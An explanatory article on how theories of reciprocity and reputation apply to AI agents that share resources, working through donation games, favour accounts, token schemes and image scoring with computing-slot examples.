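# Favour tracking among AI agents: what theories of reciprocity and reputation predict, and where they fail

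## What is favour tracking, and why would an agent accept an exchange at a loss?

Favour tracking means keeping a record of favours given and received and using it to decide whom to help. An agent that tracks favours may accept an exchange at a loss because it expects help later, from the same partner or from others who know what it did. Economists and evolutionary biologists developed the theory to explain cooperation among people and animals. It now also applies to AI agents, since agents that work for different owners have begun to share machines, data and services.

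Two AI agents, A and B, run jobs for different owners on one shared machine. A holds the next computing slot, which is worth 1 to A, whose job could wait, and 3 to B, whose deadline is close. B asks A for the slot and offers nothing in return. If A considers only this request, it refuses, because it would lose 1 and gain nothing. The next day B holds a slot that is worth 1 to B and 3 to A, and B refuses to give it up for the same reason. Over the two days each agent gets 1 from the machine, but each would have got 3 if both had given up their slots.

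Giving up the slot is an unprofitable exchange for A, meaning one that leaves an agent worse off if nothing later depends on it. *SCARCE* (Kumar, Abebe and colleagues, 2026) set up a similar situation, in which coding agents rebuilt programs under private deadlines while sharing a single machine for running code. Only one agent could use the machine at a time, and time in the queue counted against an agent's deadline, so giving way left an agent less time to finish. Unlike A and B, these agents could bid for slots with credits, but they also relied on goodwill. One explained that it would settle for the slot on offer and "bank the goodwill for my heavier build/test window later".

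### The donation game

Game theorists model this case as a donation game, in which one agent can give another a benefit b at a smaller cost c to itself (b > c > 0). For the computing slot, c = 1 and b = 3. Researchers who model reputation start from the same game, as *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* explains. They add observers who watch the donor's choice and revise their opinion of the donor.

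When two agents each decide whether to help the other, there are four possible results. Nowak (2006), in *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation*, writes them as a payoff matrix. With the values of the computing slots filled in, it looks like this:

| | The other agent helps | The other agent refuses |
|---|---|---|
| An agent that helps gets | b − c = 2 | −c = −1 |
| An agent that refuses gets | b = 3 | 0 |

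This exchange is a form of the prisoner's dilemma. An agent gets 1 more by refusing than by helping, whatever the other agent does. Both therefore refuse and get 0, although each would get 2 if both helped.

In larger groups, too, each agent does better by refusing to help, even though each one that refuses lowers the group's average. Suppose that N agents all meet one another, and that i of them always help while the rest always refuse. Per encounter, a helper averages b(i − 1)/(N − 1) − c, and a refuser averages bi/(N − 1). The refuser is ahead by c + b/(N − 1), whatever the value of i. In a group of 11 agents, the lead is 1.3 whether two of them help or nine. The group's average is (b − c)i/N, which rises from 0 when no one helps to 2 when everyone does.

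Always refusing is an evolutionarily stable strategy in this setting, which means that once nearly everyone in a large population follows it, the few who try something else do worse. A lone helper among refusers gets −1 per encounter, while the others get 0. The same argument applies without genes, when agents copy whatever strategy earns most or owners replace agents that earn little.

A later round can change the answer if its outcome depends on this one. To compare the two rounds, an agent multiplies a payoff that arrives one round later by a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. It discounts the later payoff either because it prefers to have things sooner or because the next round may never happen. With a discount factor of 0.9, a slot worth 3 tomorrow counts as 2.7 today. If B will give up tomorrow's slot only if A gives up today's, A is choosing between 1 and 2.7, so it should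 give up today's slot. If B would hand over tomorrow's slot regardless, or would never hand it over, A gains nothing by helping today.

### Why mutually profitable deals are not enough

Computer scientists encountered a version of this problem when designing agents to negotiate over resources. *Negotiating Socially Optimal Allocations of Resources* (Endriss, Maudet and colleagues, 2011) studies groups of agents that hold indivisible resources and can agree on deals to redistribute them. The agents are "myopic", meaning that each accepts a deal only if that deal, taken by itself, leaves it better off. The paper examines what allocation such a group reaches once no acceptable deal remains.

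If the agents can pay one another, they end up with the allocation that has the highest total value. Suppose agent 1 holds a resource worth 4 to it and 7 to agent 2. Agent 2 can pay 5.5 for it, which leaves each agent 1.5 better off. More generally, the parties can find payments that make a deal acceptable to all exactly when the deal raises the group's total, because there is then a gain to divide. Every deal therefore raises the total, and negotiation cannot stop while a better allocation exists. Since there are only finitely many allocations, it must stop at the best one. Sandholm proved this in 1998 for agents that pass tasks to one another.

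Without payments, the resource stays with agent 1, and the group is stuck at a total of 4 when 7 was available. Endriss and colleagues can still guarantee a Pareto optimal allocation, meaning that no change could make one agent better off without making another worse off. But they have to relax the rule slightly, so that an agent also agrees to deals that leave it as well off as before, as long as somebody gains. The guarantee is weak because agent 1 keeping its resource is Pareto optimal, and so is A keeping its computing slot.

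There is an exception when every resource is worth either 0 or 1 to each agent and the values of several resources add up. Free gifts are then enough to bring the group to its highest total, because an agent loses nothing by giving a resource it has no use for to another agent that needs it. Myopic agents will do these favours, so the difficulty lies in favours with c > 0, which they refuse.

Payments do not remove every obstacle either. Each agent needs enough money to pay for its deals, and agents that understate what a resource is worth to them to get a better price may lose a deal that would have benefited both sides. Some improvements also require complicated deals. In an example from Endriss and colleagues, agent 1 holds two resources that are worth 7 to it together but only 2 and 3 separately, while agent 2 values the pair at 8 and either resource alone at 3. If only one resource changes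 hands, agent 1 loses at least 4 and agent 2 gains only 3, so no payment can make the deal worthwhile for both. Both agents gain if agent 2 buys the pair for 7.5.

In the example of the two computing slots, the obstacle is time. If A and B could negotiate over both today's slot and tomorrow's this morning, they could swap them, and each would go from 1 to 3 without any money being paid. When the swap is spread over two days, it becomes two gifts, each of which a myopic agent refuses to make. A promise from B is not enough by itself, because once B has used today's slot, it loses 1 by keeping its word tomorrow. A favour account, a running balance of favours given and received, can link the two halves of the swap because it gives B a reason to keep the account in order.

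Money can do this as well. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes two personal assistants whose users want the same holiday accommodation on the same date. One assistant gives up some of its user's preferences, and the other pays it in a currency made for agents. The first can later spend that currency on a request that matters more to its user. Where agents can use such payments or enforceable contracts, they may have little need for favours.

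### Direct reciprocity, indirect reciprocity and paying help forward

A favour can come back to the giver by more than one route, and each route requires somebody to know something different.

In direct reciprocity, agents help those who have helped them or who can repay them. A gives B a slot on Monday, and B gives A one on Tuesday in return. Only A and B need to remember the exchange, but they must remember it accurately and meet again. *Social Closure and the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* points out that this becomes difficult in medium or large populations, where an agent has too many partners to keep track of and may misread what some of them did.

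In indirect reciprocity, agents help those who have helped others. For example, A gives B a slot, and later C, who has never dealt with A, gives A one because A has a reputation for helping. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* describes reputation as a signal of past behaviour. Indirect reciprocity needs a rule for turning actions into reputations. The simplest is image scoring, in which an agent's reputation rises when it helps and falls when it refuses.

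Indirect reciprocity also covers favours that the recipient can never return to the giver. Suppose A can help only B, B can help only C, and C can help only A. An agent that insisted that the agent it helped return the favour would soon stop helping. If each agent instead helps whoever has a record of helping, all three receive help and gain 2 per round.

When help is paid forward, A helps B, and B then helps C because B received help, not because of anything C did. Biologists call this upstream reciprocity and the reputation-based kind downstream reciprocity, terms that *Individuals reciprocate negative actions revealing negative upstream reciprocity* sets out. Paying forward requires no record of C and no reputation system. But A gains only if the chain of help happens to return to it, which may take a long time in a large population. Paying forward therefore gives a self-interested A much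 less reason to accept a loss than the other two kinds of reciprocity do.

### What an AI agent is

In game theory, an agent is anything that makes choices and has payoffs. The term "AI agent" is narrower. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* page, which accompanies a survey of 30 commercial systems as they stood at the end of 2025, describes AI agents as systems that work with little human oversight, pursue high-level goals through planning, act on the world through tools, and adapt to new tasks. They are built around a language model, which takes in a description of the situation and produces the next step. The tools turn that step into an action, such as running code, sending a message or requesting a computing slot.

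To track favours, an agent also needs memory. A language model does not by itself carry anything over between sessions, so the favour account has to be stored outside the model, somewhere the agent can read it, such as a file or database. The agents in Kumar and colleagues' study had such a memory tool, and after each task they also wrote a report on their progress and the negotiations.

Other agents must be able to tell whose account they are looking at, but an AI agent, unlike a person or animal, has no body or face to recognise it by. It has only a name, account or cryptographic key, which may be issued by its owner, a platform, or a public registry such as ERC-8004, a proposed standard for the Ethereum blockchain described in *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026). *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes a stricter system, in which every agent would need a permanent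 cryptographic identifier bound to its owner's verified legal identity before it could enter a market. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites the economists Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh, who observe that the infrastructure for identifying and registering AI agents is missing. Of the 30 systems in the AI Agent Index, only one signed its requests cryptographically.

An agent acts for a principal, the person or organisation that bears its gains and losses. When A gives up a slot worth 1, A's owner waits longer for a result. It is not always obvious who else is accountable for what the agent does, because one company may supply the language model, a second may build the agent on it, and a third may deploy it.

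### What theories of reciprocity assume

Neighbours in a village meet most of the conditions for reciprocity without anyone arranging them. They recognise each other, remember roughly who did what, and expect to be there next year. For software agents, someone has to provide a lasting identity, a record of past exchanges, and the prospect of meeting again.

The first condition is a lasting identity. A benefits from doing B a favour only if it can recognise B when they meet again, and a good reputation is worth protecting only if its holder cannot easily do without it. Gatta and colleagues model an agent that can either keep earning from its reputation or exploit it through a single act of misconduct and start again from a worse position. How well reputation restrains this agent depends on how much it costs to return and how slowly a new reputation builds up.

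Theorists also assume accurate records, at least in the basic models. If A's log shows that B owes a slot but B's log shows that they are even, A will see B's refusal as a default, although B thinks it is fair. Indirect reciprocity also requires the record to reach third parties who did not see the original favour.

The agents must also expect enough further encounters, and care enough about them, for later help to outweigh the present loss. The agent that received help must at some point have something the other wants. If B never has a slot that A could use, A's favour account with B is useless to A, however faithfully B keeps it.

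Models of reciprocity also assume that whoever decides whether to help bears the result, an assumption so natural for people and animals that it is rarely stated. In the computing slot example, the language model decides whether to give way, but its principal loses the 1 and may later receive the 3. The prospect of a returned favour therefore gives the agent a reason to help only if it gives weight to its principal's later gain.

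## How does a favour account between two agents work?

The simplest favour account involves only two agents. Each records the resources that the other's help has saved it and the resources it has used to help the other, and it checks the balance when the other asks for something.

One simple rule is tit-for-tat, in which an agent helps at first and then does whatever its partner did last time. Sen (1996) argued in *Reciprocity* that this rule suits few real tasks because it doesn't account for the size of a favour. Suppose A spends five minutes collecting B's photographs and then asks B for a lift to the airport, which will take B two hours. Under tit-for-tat, B would agree, and would agree again if A repeated the request before B had needed anything. If agents instead helped only those who had already helped them, no agent would ever help first.

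### Sen's probabilistic rule

Sen's answer was to leave each decision partly to chance. An agent's balance B with a partner is the total that the partner's help has saved it, minus the total extra cost of helping that partner. A positive balance means that the agent has received more than it has given. When the partner asks for a favour that would cost the agent C, the agent agrees with probability

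P = 1 / (1 + exp[(C − βM − B) / τ])

The probability of agreeing falls as the cost of the favour increases and rises with the balance. M is the average cost of the agent's own tasks, so an extra cost of 10 has little effect if those tasks usually cost 1,000. The constant β sets how generous the agent is to a stranger. With an empty account, the agent agrees half the time to a favour that costs βM. τ sets how sharply the probability changes around that point, and a value close to zero makes it almost a cut-off. Because some first requests succeed by chance, the agents do not get stuck waiting for each other to help first.

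Sen used β = 0.5 and τ = 0.75. Take the two agents with computing slots, where giving up a slot costs 1 and receiving one is worth 3, and suppose that each agent's own jobs cost 2 on average, so that βM = 1. The rule then gives these probabilities:

| Request | Balance of the agent asked | Chance that it agrees |
|---|---|---|
| B asks A for the first time | 0 | 50% |
| B asks again after receiving one slot and returning nothing | −1 | 21% |
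| B asks again after receiving two slots and returning nothing | −2 | 6% |
| A asks B after giving B one slot | 3 | 98% |
| Either asks after one favour in each direction | 2 | 94% |

If B never returns favours, A soon refuses most of its requests. The probability that A agrees never reaches zero, but B would need to make about 78 requests on average to get four slots.

The last row shows why agents that follow the rule become more generous to each other over time. In this example, each agent gains 3 and loses 1 when they exchange favours, so both balances rise by 2. Sen writes that one agent's balance is always the negative of the other's, but this is true only if the receiver gains exactly as much from a favour as the giver loses. A high balance also makes an agent slow to stop helping a partner who no longer reciprocates. After ten favours in each direction, A's balance is 20, and if B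 then stopped helping, A would still agree at least half the time until B had taken 20 more slots.

Sen tested the balance rule on agents that delivered packages from a central depot along four routes. Before setting out, an agent could ask another agent taking the same route to deliver its package too. Helping took extra effort, both to carry the added load and to travel any distance beyond the helper's own destination. In groups of up to 100 agents with 500 deliveries each, agents that always helped travelled about a third less than agents that worked alone, and agents that used the balance rule did almost as well.

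Sen then added selfish agents, which asked for help but never gave it. In a group of 100 agents, 25 of them selfish, the selfish agents did better than the reciprocating ones when there were few deliveries to make and worse when there were many. A selfish agent could get help from each new partner because the reciprocating agents did not share their balances with one another. Once its partners stopped helping, it had to carry its own packages, while the others went on helping each other. These agents were selfish from the start, so the simulation does not cover a partner that builds up a large balance and then stops helping.

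Tit-for-tat agents had lower average costs than agents using Sen's rule, by less than 5%, partly because they stopped helping a selfish agent at its first refusal. Sen's rule leaves the balance unchanged after a refusal, and Sen suggested deducting something for it. But tit-for-tat spread the work much less evenly, since some agents could keep receiving help without doing their share. Sen doubted that such a group would hold together in real life.

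### When does helping pay?

Sen's agents follow the balance rule because Sen programmed them to. An owner who could choose the program would want to know whether an agent gains by returning favours rather than only accepting them.

Suppose that in every round exactly one of the two agents needs a slot that the other holds, and that each is equally likely to be the one in need. If both always help, each gains b half the time and pays c half the time, which averages (b − c)/2 per round. Suppose also that after a single refusal neither ever helps the other again. An agent that refuses saves c today and loses everything it would have gained from the next round onwards. With a discount factor δ, that loss is worth δ(b − c)/2 + δ²(b − c)/2 + …, which adds up to δ(b − c)/[2(1 − δ)]. Helping pays if

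c ≤ δ(b − c) / [2(1 − δ)], which rearranges to δ ≥ 2c/(b + c).

For the computing slots, the threshold is 2/(3 + 1) = 1/2. If the agents discount later rounds only because they may not meet again, they need at least an even chance of another round after each one. If a slot were worth only 1.5 to the receiver, the threshold would rise to 0.8. Multiplying both the giver's loss and the receiver's gain by ten would leave the threshold unchanged, because it depends only on their ratio.

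The threat to stop helping works only if A can tell whether B refused to help or was unable to. B may say that it has no slot to spare, and A may be unable to check. If A ended the relationship whenever B didn't help, it would sometimes punish B for having nothing to give, but if A accepted every excuse, B could keep refusing without losing A's help. Economic models of favour trading deal with this problem.

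### The one-token account

*Efficient cooperation by exchanging favors* (Olszewski and Safronov, 2018) traces one way to keep a favour account to a 2001 model by the economist Markus Möbius. In the model, two agents get chances to help each other at random times, and neither can see when the other has a chance. They count favours with tokens, which economists call chips. An agent that receives a favour hands over a token, and an agent with no tokens left has no claim to help until it earns a token by doing a favour. The tokens only keep count between the two agents, so unlike scrip, which is transferable, they are worth nothing to third parties.

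The smallest account of this kind has one token. The agent that holds it can claim the next favour and owes nothing in the meantime. Let H be the expected value, from now on, of holding the token, and N the value of being without it. If the holder needs help, it receives b and gives up the token. If the other agent needs help, the holder refuses and keeps the token. Each case has a probability of one half, so

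H = ½(b + δN) + ½δH

N = ½(−c + δH) + ½δN

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives H − N = (b + c)/2, because the terms with δ cancel. The agent without the token therefore gives up c to gain a token next round, which is worth δ(b + c)/2 now. It is willing to do so if δ ≥ 2c/(b + c), the same threshold as before. In the computing-slot example, the agent gives up 1 to earn a token worth 2, or 1.8 after discounting for the one-round delay at δ = 0.9.

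Nobody has to judge excuses in this account, because an agent that hides a free slot does not earn the token. But the token holder does nothing when its partner needs help, which happens in half of all rounds, so half of the worthwhile favours go undone. Each agent gains an average of 0.5 per round instead of a possible 1.

### Why not allow more debt?

With more tokens in circulation, an agent can receive several favours in a row before it must return one. Olszewski and Safronov show that in the long run the two agents spend equal time in every possible division of the tokens. A favour goes undone only when the agent in need has no tokens. With m tokens in total, this happens in one round out of m + 1. Their equations, applied to the computing slots, give the following figures:

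| Tokens in total | Favours left undone | Average gain per agent per round | Smallest discount factor at which both agents keep to the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 1/5 | 0.80 | 0.93 |

More tokens require more patience because an agent benefits from an additional token only after spending those it already has. Suppose δ is 0.95 and each agent starts with one token. An agent that has spent its token cannot get help until it gives some, and returning the favour is worth 2.13 to it. If each agent starts with two tokens, an agent that owes one favour can still claim another, so returning the favour is worth only 1.69.

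That is still more than the 1 it gives up by doing the favour, so the debtor repays. The agent that is already owed nearly everything has the weakest incentive to do another favour. With four tokens in total, an agent that holds three gains only 1.11 by earning the fourth. If δ fell to 0.9, it would rather refuse, and the account would not work as designed.

Abdulkadiroğlu and Bagwell (2013) report in *Trust, Reciprocity, and Favors in Cooperative Relationships* that the one-token account is the best of this type for agents of intermediate patience. Olszewski and Safronov prove that sufficiently patient agents can use enough tokens that almost no worthwhile favour goes undone. Their proof covers two agents in symmetric positions, each with only two possible private situations, such as having a slot to spare or not.

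If the agents' positions are asymmetric, they may need to award a token for a favour only with some probability, so that tokens and favours no longer trade one for one. When there are more than two private situations, even that may not be enough. In one example that Olszewski and Safronov analyse, agents using simple tokens do no better than they would with no account.

### Forgiving old debts

Besides raising the debt limit, agents can recover lost favours by letting debts shrink over time. Abdulkadiroğlu and Bagwell study two agents who can give each other part or all of an income that arrives at random. In each round at most one of them receives income, and an agent without income cannot tell whether the other received any. In their best account of this kind, the favour owed shrinks after every round in which nobody gives anything. A debtor that receives income in the very next round must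 hand over all of it. After one round without giving, it can settle the debt with less, and after two with less still.

Shrinking debts give the creditor a reason to keep helping. In a one-token account, the creditor can stop helping and keep its full claim until the debtor repays. When claims shrink, a creditor that hides an opportunity to help loses part of what it is owed, because its partner sees only a quiet round. It therefore does better to give something, though less than a debtor would have to. In Abdulkadiroğlu and Bagwell's model, the agents gain more in total this way than from a one-token account. Debts must not shrink too fast, however, or the debtor would do better to wait than to repay.

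Hauser and Hopenhayn (2008), in *Trading Favors*, reach a similar result in a model where opportunities to do favours can arise at any moment. Agents can get considerably higher payoffs than they would by trading favours one for one if the exchange rate depends on how much an agent is already owed and claims grow or shrink over time. In the best arrangements, the indebted agent's prospects improve while no favours are exchanged.

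Two agents can also do without an account and instead both stop cooperating for a time after any round in which neither gives anything. Abdulkadiroğlu and Bagwell find that this works well when rounds without an opportunity to give are rare, because honest agents are then seldom punished, and that it can even work better than an account. If such rounds are common and many favours fail to produce the intended benefit, this punishment supports no cooperation. They also find that agents can often gain by being especially generous in the first round, when neither yet owes anything.

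A program can make an account forgiving by limiting its memory. In *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition*, Pant and Yu (2026) have agents respond to the average of a partner's behaviour over a fixed number of recent periods, so older favours and refusals drop out. They also cap the strength of the response, which prevents one bad episode from setting off escalating reprisals.

### Favours of unequal or private value

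So far, the giver of every favour has lost 1 and the receiver has gained 3. In real requests these amounts vary, and an agent may be the only one who knows what a particular slot is worth to it.

A one-for-one token account handles some of this variation without anyone having to state a value. If most favours cost 1 and are worth 3, and δ is 0.9, a token is worth 1.8 to an agent that might earn or spend it. Its holder will not spend it on help worth 1.2, and the other agent will not accept a task costing 2 to earn it. But the account also prevents some exchanges that would leave the pair better off. The holder would rather save its token than spend it on help worth 1.5, even if giving that help costs only 1. An urgent task that would save the receiver 10 also goes undone if it would cost the giver 2, because the token the giver would earn is worth only 1.8.

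Sen's rule can record favours of any size, and each agent needs only its own savings and costs to compute its balance. But Sen assumes that the two agents agree on what a favour cost, and expects large disagreements to prevent lasting cooperation. If A thinks it gave up a valuable slot and B thinks the slot was spare, both can follow the rule and still each conclude that the other is in debt. A separate problem is that an agent may deliberately exaggerate its costs.

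Making favours smaller sometimes helps, but it doesn't change the threshold of 2c/(b + c) if costs and benefits shrink in proportion. *Favor-trading with Concave Utility Functions* (Kalla, 2010) considers agents who value the first units of a resource more than later ones. An agent with plenty then loses very little by giving away a small share, while a partner with nothing gains a lot. Such agents can trade sufficiently small favours however heavily they discount the future.

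In one of Kalla's examples, the agents first share half of each opportunity in a one-token account. They then switch to smaller favours and an account that can also be even. Their joint payoff rises from 0.696 to as much as 0.722 per round with the same patience, on a scale where using a whole opportunity alone is worth 1.

The giver may also be the only one who knows what a favour costs. Degan, Li and Xie (2024), in *Favor Exchange with Private Costs*, study pairs in which each favour brings the receiver a fixed benefit and has either a low or a high cost to the giver. Only the low-cost favours benefit the pair overall. Two self-interested agents cannot sustain an exchange of every low-cost favour and no high-cost ones, because an agent with a low cost can always pretend its cost is high. Limiting how far the account can go out of balance reduces this temptation. Each agent gives low-cost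 favours until one has received a set number more than it has given, and then the rule changes to benefit the agent that has given more.

Degan and colleagues tested this game on people, who scored an average of 63% on an index of how fully they realised the possible gains. Most of their behaviour fitted simple strategies that ignored the balance, such as never helping or helping whenever they would lose little by it. Strategies based on a limited account explained between 10% and 30% of the data. Displaying the balance made these strategies about 10% more common, although the participants could already see the full history of favours and the display did not change the incentives. The participants avoided accounts that required an agent at its debt limit to give favours even at a very large loss to itself, including when those accounts would have brought higher gains.

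An agent may also not know how patient its partner is. For example, an agent whose owner will retire it next week has little reason to repay a favour, and its partner may not know about the plan. Kalla's doctoral thesis, *Essays in Favor-Trading*, studies pairs in which favour trading is worthwhile for patient agents but not for impatient ones, and neither agent knows which kind the other is. According to Abdulkadiroğlu and Bagwell's summary, patient agents can distinguish themselves from impatient ones and then begin to trade favours. In symmetric equilibria, where both agents follow the same strategy, they must do this within a limited time, because their beliefs about each other eventually become too different.

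### A balance that agents learn to use

In Sen's rule and the token accounts, a designer decides what counts as a favour. In *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024) had agents estimate this for themselves. The agents used reinforcement learning, which means trying actions and repeating those that bring high rewards. Such agents usually end up refusing to cooperate in games like the prisoner's dilemma. Zhou and colleagues added a second reward for returning good and bad treatment, and called the resulting agents Reciprocators.

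A Reciprocator first estimates how much its partner's latest action changed the Reciprocator's expected total reward, compared with what the partner does on average. Suppose A is a Reciprocator that asks B for a slot worth 3 to A, and B agrees half the time. A expects 1.5 from a request, so B's agreement has an influence of +1.5 and its refusal −1.5, counting only the immediate effect. Help that B always gives has no influence, because A already expects it.

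The Reciprocator keeps a running balance of these influences and updates it at every step:

new balance = old balance + partner's influence on the Reciprocator − Reciprocator's influence on the partner

A Reciprocator's bonus at each step is the old balance multiplied by its influence on its partner. If A is a Reciprocator with a balance of 1.5, and giving B a slot would have an influence of +1.5 on B, then A receives a bonus of 2.25 for giving it. The bonus is larger than the 1 that A loses by giving the slot, and the favour brings the balance back to zero. If B had refused and left the balance at −1.5, A would earn the same bonus by refusing in turn.

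This balance counts a favour given by its value to the partner, whereas Sen's counts it by what the giver gave up. Giving one slot and receiving one therefore cancel out, and a long history of mutual help does not build up credit that a partner could later exploit. A sufficiently negative balance can also justify harming a partner, whereas Sen's agents only withhold help.

Zhou and colleagues tested the method in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and in a game called Coins, where an agent gains 1 by picking up any coin, but the other agent loses 2 if the coin was its own. Reciprocators steered ordinary self-interested learners towards mutually beneficial behaviour. They also resisted exploitation by agents with more complex methods for influencing how an opponent learns. Reciprocators judged a partner against an estimate of its usual behaviour. They updated this estimate gradually, using several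 past episodes, which made it harder for the partner to manipulate.

These agents learned each game from scratch and were not built on language models. They could also see the full state of the game, every action, and every reward the other agent received. Two agents working for different owners would rarely have that information. If A cannot see what a slot is worth to B, A has to estimate its own influence on B from what B does or says.

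## What does image scoring predict, and where does it break down?

A favour account between two agents is of little use if they seldom meet again. On a machine shared by a hundred agents, A may have to ask for a slot from an agent it has never dealt with. That agent has no balance to consult, but it can look at A's image score, which rises each time A helps anyone and falls each time A refuses.

Unlike a favour account, an image score doesn't change when an agent receives help. Suppose A gets slots from ten agents and gives one slot to an eleventh. The ten would each record in their favour accounts that A owes them something, but A's image score is +1. Similarly, an agent with a score of +5 still has +5 after receiving five favours. An agent that never holds a slot anyone wants can keep receiving help with a score of zero.

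### Nowak and Sigmund's model

Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, simulated a population of 100 players. In each round, the program picked a donor and a recipient at random. The donor could give up 0.1 units of payoff to give the recipient 1. The donor's image score rose by one if it helped and fell by one if it refused, within a range from −5 to +5. The recipient's score did not change.

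Each player had a fixed threshold k and helped only recipients whose score was at least k. A player with k = −5 helped everyone, and a player with k = +6 helped no one. All scores started at zero, so a player with k = 0 helped newcomers but refused anyone who had refused help more often than they had given it.

A generation lasted 125 rounds. Each player took part in 2.5 of them on average, too few for favours to come back from the same partner. Players then left offspring in proportion to their payoffs, and the offspring inherited their parent's threshold but not its score. Nowak and Sigmund started with a random mix of thresholds. After 150 generations nearly all players had a threshold of k = 0, and after 166 all of them did.

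Cooperation depended on players looking at the recipient's score. When Nowak and Sigmund simulated players that considered only their own score, donors helped less than 0.1% of the time.

These players knew everyone's score. In another set of simulations, only the recipient and about ten randomly chosen onlookers saw each decision, and cooperation became harder to sustain in larger groups. Players with thresholds of zero or less made up 90% of the population in groups of 20, 47% in groups of 50 and 18% in groups of 100, although the number of encounters per player was the same in all three. A favour in these simulations also gave the recipient ten times what the giver lost, whereas a computing slot gives the recipient only three times what the giver loses.

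### How often must partners know the record?

Nowak and Sigmund used a simpler model to work out how widely records must be known. An agent has a good image if it helped on its last turn as donor and a bad image if it refused. "Discriminators" help partners with a good image and refuse partners with a bad one. They know a partner's image with probability q and otherwise assume it is good. In each round an agent is equally likely to be donor or recipient, and another round follows with probability w.

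Suppose that all the other agents are discriminators and that A has to decide whether to help. Helping costs c and gives A a good image until its next turn as donor. As a recipient with a good image, A always gets help. With a bad image, it gets help only from partners that do not know its record, which happens with probability 1 − q. A good image is therefore worth bq each time A is a recipient. Before its next turn as donor, A can expect to be a recipient this many times:

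w/2 + (w/2)² + (w/2)³ + … = w/(2 − w)

Each term is the probability that the game continues for one more round and that A is again the recipient. Helping pays if

c < bq · w/(2 − w)

Since w/(2 − w) is always less than 1, helping can leave an agent better off only if **q > c/b**, however long the agents expect to keep interacting. Nowak and Sigmund compare this to Hamilton's rule in biology, under which animals evolve to help relatives if their degree of relatedness exceeds c/b. Here q, the chance of knowing a partner's record, takes the place of relatedness.

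For the computing slots, c/b is 1/3, so partners must know an agent's record in more than a third of their meetings. If a slot were worth only 1.5 to the receiver, they would have to know it in more than two thirds. The agents must also expect enough rounds. Rearranging the inequality shows that the average number, 1/(1 − w), must exceed (bq + c)/(bq − c):

| Chance that a partner knows the record | Average number of rounds must exceed |
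|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 3/4 | 2.6 |
| 1/2 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 11 |
| 1/3 or less | No number is enough |

If partners always know the record, the condition becomes w > 2c/(b + c), which is also the threshold for a favour account between two agents. Agents that keep changing partners then have as much reason to help as two agents that keep meeting each other.

This calculation assumes that everyone else discriminates. A good image is worth less if many agents refuse everyone, since those agents ignore it. With w = 0.9 and everyone's record known to all, discriminators do better than agents that always refuse only if they make up more than 41% of the group, so a few discriminators could not establish cooperation in a group of refusers.

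### Why cooperation comes and goes

In Nowak and Sigmund's first simulation, offspring always kept their parent's threshold, and every player ended up at k = 0. When each offspring instead had a 0.1% chance of adopting a random threshold, the population cycled endlessly. Discriminators displaced the refusers. Once hardly any refusers were left, agents that helped everyone did as well as discriminators, so the number of agents that helped everyone could grow by chance. When there were enough of them, refusers could exploit them and spread again.

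Nowak and Sigmund analysed this process in a two-round model where every agent is both a donor and a recipient in each round. With the values of the computing slots, when a few refusers enter a group of discriminators and unconditional helpers, the refusers die out at once if more than two thirds of the group are discriminators. They take over if fewer than half are.

If the share of discriminators is between a half and two thirds, refusers spread at first but eventually die out. While they spread, the unconditional helpers lose ground to the discriminators, so the group ends up with more discriminators. Refusers that arrive often can therefore make cooperation last longer. If they arrive rarely, the share of discriminators has time to drift below one half.

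### The cost of refusing a refuser

Discriminators also damage their own reputations when they refuse to help refusers. Suppose A has a bad image and asks C for a slot. C saves 1 by refusing, but its own image becomes bad because the score does not depend on why C refused. If partners always know the record and w is 0.9, a good image is worth 3 × 0.9/1.1 = 2.45, so C does better by helping A.

The calculation would be the same if A had a good image, because C would still lose 1 by giving up the slot and refusing would still damage C's image. If a good image is worth more than 1, C should help everyone, and if it is worth less, C should help no one. C has no reason to discriminate in either case. If all agents protect their images by helping everyone, refusers get as much help as anyone else. A good image then brings no advantage, so agents no longer have a reason to help.

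Nowak and Sigmund recognised that discriminators lower their own scores when they punish others by refusing to help. In their simpler model this has no effect once everyone discriminates, because nobody has a bad image and nobody refuses. However, *A tale of two defectors* (Panchanathan and Boyd, 2003) showed that image scoring cannot support indirect reciprocity once agents make errors. Leimar and Hammerstein had already questioned image scoring in 2001. Milinski (2016), in *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions*, reports that theorists using a more complex population structure found that image scoring did worse than standing, under which an agent can refuse to help someone with a bad reputation without losing its own good one.

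Four agents are enough to show how a mistake spreads. Suppose A, B, C and D are all discriminators, start with good images and can see each other's last decision as donor. In round 1, A tries to give B a slot, but its message gets lost and the attempt is logged as a refusal.

| Round | Agent that asks | Agent that holds the slot | Result | Agents with a bad image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | A | A tries to help, but the log shows a refusal | A |
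| 2 | A | C | C refuses because A has a bad image | A, C |
| 3 | C | D | D refuses because C has a bad image | A, C, D |
| 4 | D | B | B refuses because D has a bad image | A, B, C, D |

From then on, nobody helps, and the group loses the 2 it would have gained from each favour, although no agent meant to exploit another. If A and B had kept a pairwise favour account, the mistake would have affected only them.

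The damage depends on who asks whom. If B had asked A again in round 2, A would have helped and recovered its good image. A discriminator always takes on the image of the agent that asked it for help, because it helps agents with a good image and refuses those with a bad one. If requests are random and no agent makes another mistake, the bad image spreads to all four agents with probability 1/4 and disappears with probability 3/4.

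Further mistakes make this worse, because a group in which everyone has a bad image cannot recover by following the rule. In a large group where 5% of attempts to help fail, the share of agents with a good image shrinks by 5% each time everyone has had a turn as donor, and falls below half after 14 turns each.

A running score gives agents some protection when they refuse to help. If C had a score of +4, refusing A would reduce it only to +3, and other agents would still help C. Nowak and Sigmund calculated that a population in which everyone uses k = 0 can return to full cooperation if up to 74% of its members start with scores below zero. But a high score does not give C a reason to refuse A in particular, because refusing an agent that always helps would also lower C's score by only one point.

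Nowak and Sigmund also tried strategies that considered both agents' scores. The strategy that evolved most often helped recipients with a score of at least zero, but only while the donor's own score was below 1. An agent with this strategy does not help others to raise its score higher than it needs. Donors in this simulation helped 55% of the time.

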